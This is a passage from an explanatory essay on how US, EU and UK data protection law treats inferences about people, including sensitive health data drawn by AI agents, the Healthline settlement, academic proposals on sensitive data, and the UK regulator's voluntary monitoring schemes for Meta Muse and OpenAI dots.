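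In the United States, state laws contain some of the most explicit rules on inferences. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, an inference is personal information if a company draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or similar traits. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, confirmed in a 2022 opinion that people who ask for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even those a company drew from public records. The company does not have to explain the algorithm that produced them.

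A Californian could therefore ask an assistant's operator whether it has inferred that they are Muslim. Getting the inference deleted may be harder, because the Act's right to deletion covers information that a company collected *from* the consumer, and the company could argue that it produced the inference itself.

Californians can also limit how companies use their sensitive information, except when a company collects or processes it without aiming to infer characteristics about them. A map service that used the dialysis search only to find clinics could rely on this exception, but in the EU its purpose would not matter.

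### Healthline's article titles

On 1 July 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a publisher of health articles. According to the state, Healthline kept sharing readers' data with advertising companies after the readers had opted out. The data included article titles, some of which suggested that the reader already had a diagnosis. One of these articles was for people who had recently learned they had HIV.

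The state relied on the Act's purpose limitation rule, which allows a company to use data only in ways that are compatible with its reason for collecting them or that people would reasonably expect. Readers would not expect a publisher to tell advertisers about a possible diagnosis. This argument does not require proof that any particular reader was ill, and it could extend to an agent that passes a health-related request to a tool that does not need it. But the case settled, so no court tested the argument. Healthline agreed to stop sharing article titles that suggest a diagnosis. That promise does not cover the titles of general articles on symptoms, which advertisers could still use as weak evidence of illness.

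### Washington's health-data law

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers companies outside the medical system. Its definition of health data includes information about people seeking health services, so the dialysis search would probably qualify without any inference. It also includes health information that a company derives from unrelated data, for example with machine learning. Companies need a person's consent to collect or share health data unless doing so is necessary to provide something the person requested, and people can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

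Under guidance from Washington's attorney general, a record that someone bought toiletries is not ordinarily health data, but a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" is, even if the retailer calculated it from such purchases. So a grocery service that received an agent's order for low-sodium food would not necessarily hold health data, but it would if it used the order to label the user as having high blood pressure. The Act's rule on derived data applies when a company makes the inference, whereas the EU judgments can apply as soon as the data make an inference possible.

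### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data that go into an inference better than the inference itself, and gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. People have rights to see and correct their data, but the Court of Justice had interpreted these rights narrowly for assessments of a person. In *YS* (2014), it held that immigration applicants could not use data protection law to see the legal analysis in their files.

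"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a new right for "high-risk" inferences, which damage someone's privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before making such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why it is relevant to the decision, and show that the data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge the result. For its age prediction, OpenAI would have to explain why the hours when someone chats are fair evidence of their age, and would probably have to publish the error rates that it does not currently disclose.

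A common objection to the right is that it would force companies to reveal trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that it would have to be balanced against such interests, but a company can report how often its inferences are wrong without publishing its model. The right also depends on someone making an inference, so it would not apply to a tool server that merely stores ten years of searches, even though a thief or a later owner could infer people's illnesses from them.

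### Whether "sensitive data" still works as a category

Article 9 covers that kind of storage, but Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that if the law counts everything from which someone could infer a sensitive attribute, nearly all personal data become sensitive. He adds that if the law leaves inferences out, companies can avoid the rules by predicting attributes they aren't allowed to ask about. Solove would therefore drop the category of sensitive data and regulate data according to the harm and risk their use creates.

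The studies of older records support the first half of this argument. In the Facebook Likes study, for example, a list of sensitive pages would have missed most of the evidence of sexual orientation. But some records reveal much more than others. A court could treat the arguments of tool calls as sensitive but not the tools' names and order, which did not help the observer in PrivacyTrace. It would have to revise that judgement as models improved.

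Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri suggest another way to keep the category in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021). They would look mainly at whether a company intends to use data to learn something sensitive, and would also consider the context in case a company claims no such intention. Their test would exclude most restaurant searches but include a search log that a company sold to health insurers. However, it conflicts with *Meta Platforms*, where the Court held that the company's aim is irrelevant.

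Solove acknowledges that harm and risk are harder to judge than whether data is on a list, but considers the list's simplicity an illusion. His argument is convincing for searches for step-free routes, but less so for searches for dialysis clinics. A regulator can find the word "dialysis" in a log before anyone has misused it, while the harm may be a rejected job application that the applicant never connects with the search. For agents, it would make sense to keep strict rules for such obvious cases and judge weaker clues by what companies do with them.

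### What the UK regulator agreed with Meta and OpenAI

The UK kept the GDPR's rules on sensitive data after leaving the EU, but the three judgments came later and do not bind UK courts. General guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives more weight to how certain an inference is and whether an organisation draws it deliberately. Under that guidance, the dialysis search would probably be sensitive, but the step-free route probably would not be unless the company tried to work out why the traveller needed it.

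In January 2026, the ICO published a report on agents, which the law firm Wiggin summarises as warning that they can infer new personal information at scale, including sensitive data. The ICO considered it essential to identify who is legally responsible for controlling an agent. In October, it announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). It then asked companies building agents for evidence on 30 points by 20 November, including how they isolate sessions and make logs tamper-evident (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). Isolation makes it harder to link a user's tasks. Tamper-evident logs help investigators find out what an agent did, but if they contain full arguments, they also preserve the material for inferences.

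Meta committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme when it launched Muse in the UK, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (24 November 2026). The scheme is meant to let the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. Before the launch, the ICO told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data. Including the wider public matters because Muse also profiles its users' contacts.

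Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) reported that Dots reached Plus and Pro subscribers in the UK on 2 December. The ICO issued a statement the same day in almost the same words, according to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*. OpenAI had also agreed to a voluntary scheme after a similar reminder of its duties.

Neither statement gives a reporting schedule or defines what would count as a problem, and the ICO did not say that it had checked either product and found it lawful. KBY Technologies cites a report that the ICO refused a freedom of information request for its correspondence with Meta about Muse. The ICO's formal guidance on agents is reportedly due in spring 2027. Both companies still have to comply with UK data protection law, but outsiders cannot tell from these schemes what Muse or dots infer about people.
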